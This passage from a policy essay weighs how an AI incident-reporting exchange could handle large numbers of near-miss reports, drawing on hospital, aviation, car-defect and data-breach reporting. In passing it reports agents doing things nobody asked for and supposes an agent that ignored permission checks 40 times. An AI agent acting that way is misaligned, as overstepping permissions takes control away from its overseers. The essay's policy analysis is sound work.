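GovAI's first recommendation would greatly increase the number of reports. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post, that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which agents did things nobody had asked for. An official who received a separate report on each episode could easily overlook the few that matter.

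An exchange with enough staff can handle a large volume of reports. NASA's system for pilots has received more than two million since the mid-1970s, roughly 40,000 a year, and still produces regular warnings. But an AI exchange would have to pay analysts before their work produced many results.

Raising the threshold also has drawbacks, especially if its wording is loose. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that denied their vehicles had safety defects when regulators asked for documents, and one later recalled vehicles for the fault it had denied. Some American states excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies then stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this gap. A rule that covers only "significant" near misses would similarly let developers decide that theirs were not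 significant.

Grouping events by cause would probably work better than setting a high reporting threshold. If a developer found that its agent had ignored permission checks 40 times during a preview, it could send one report giving the cause and the number of events and sessions. It could send a short notice within days and the explanation later. Rivals would read one document instead of 40, and they could use the session count to estimate how often their own agents might do the same.
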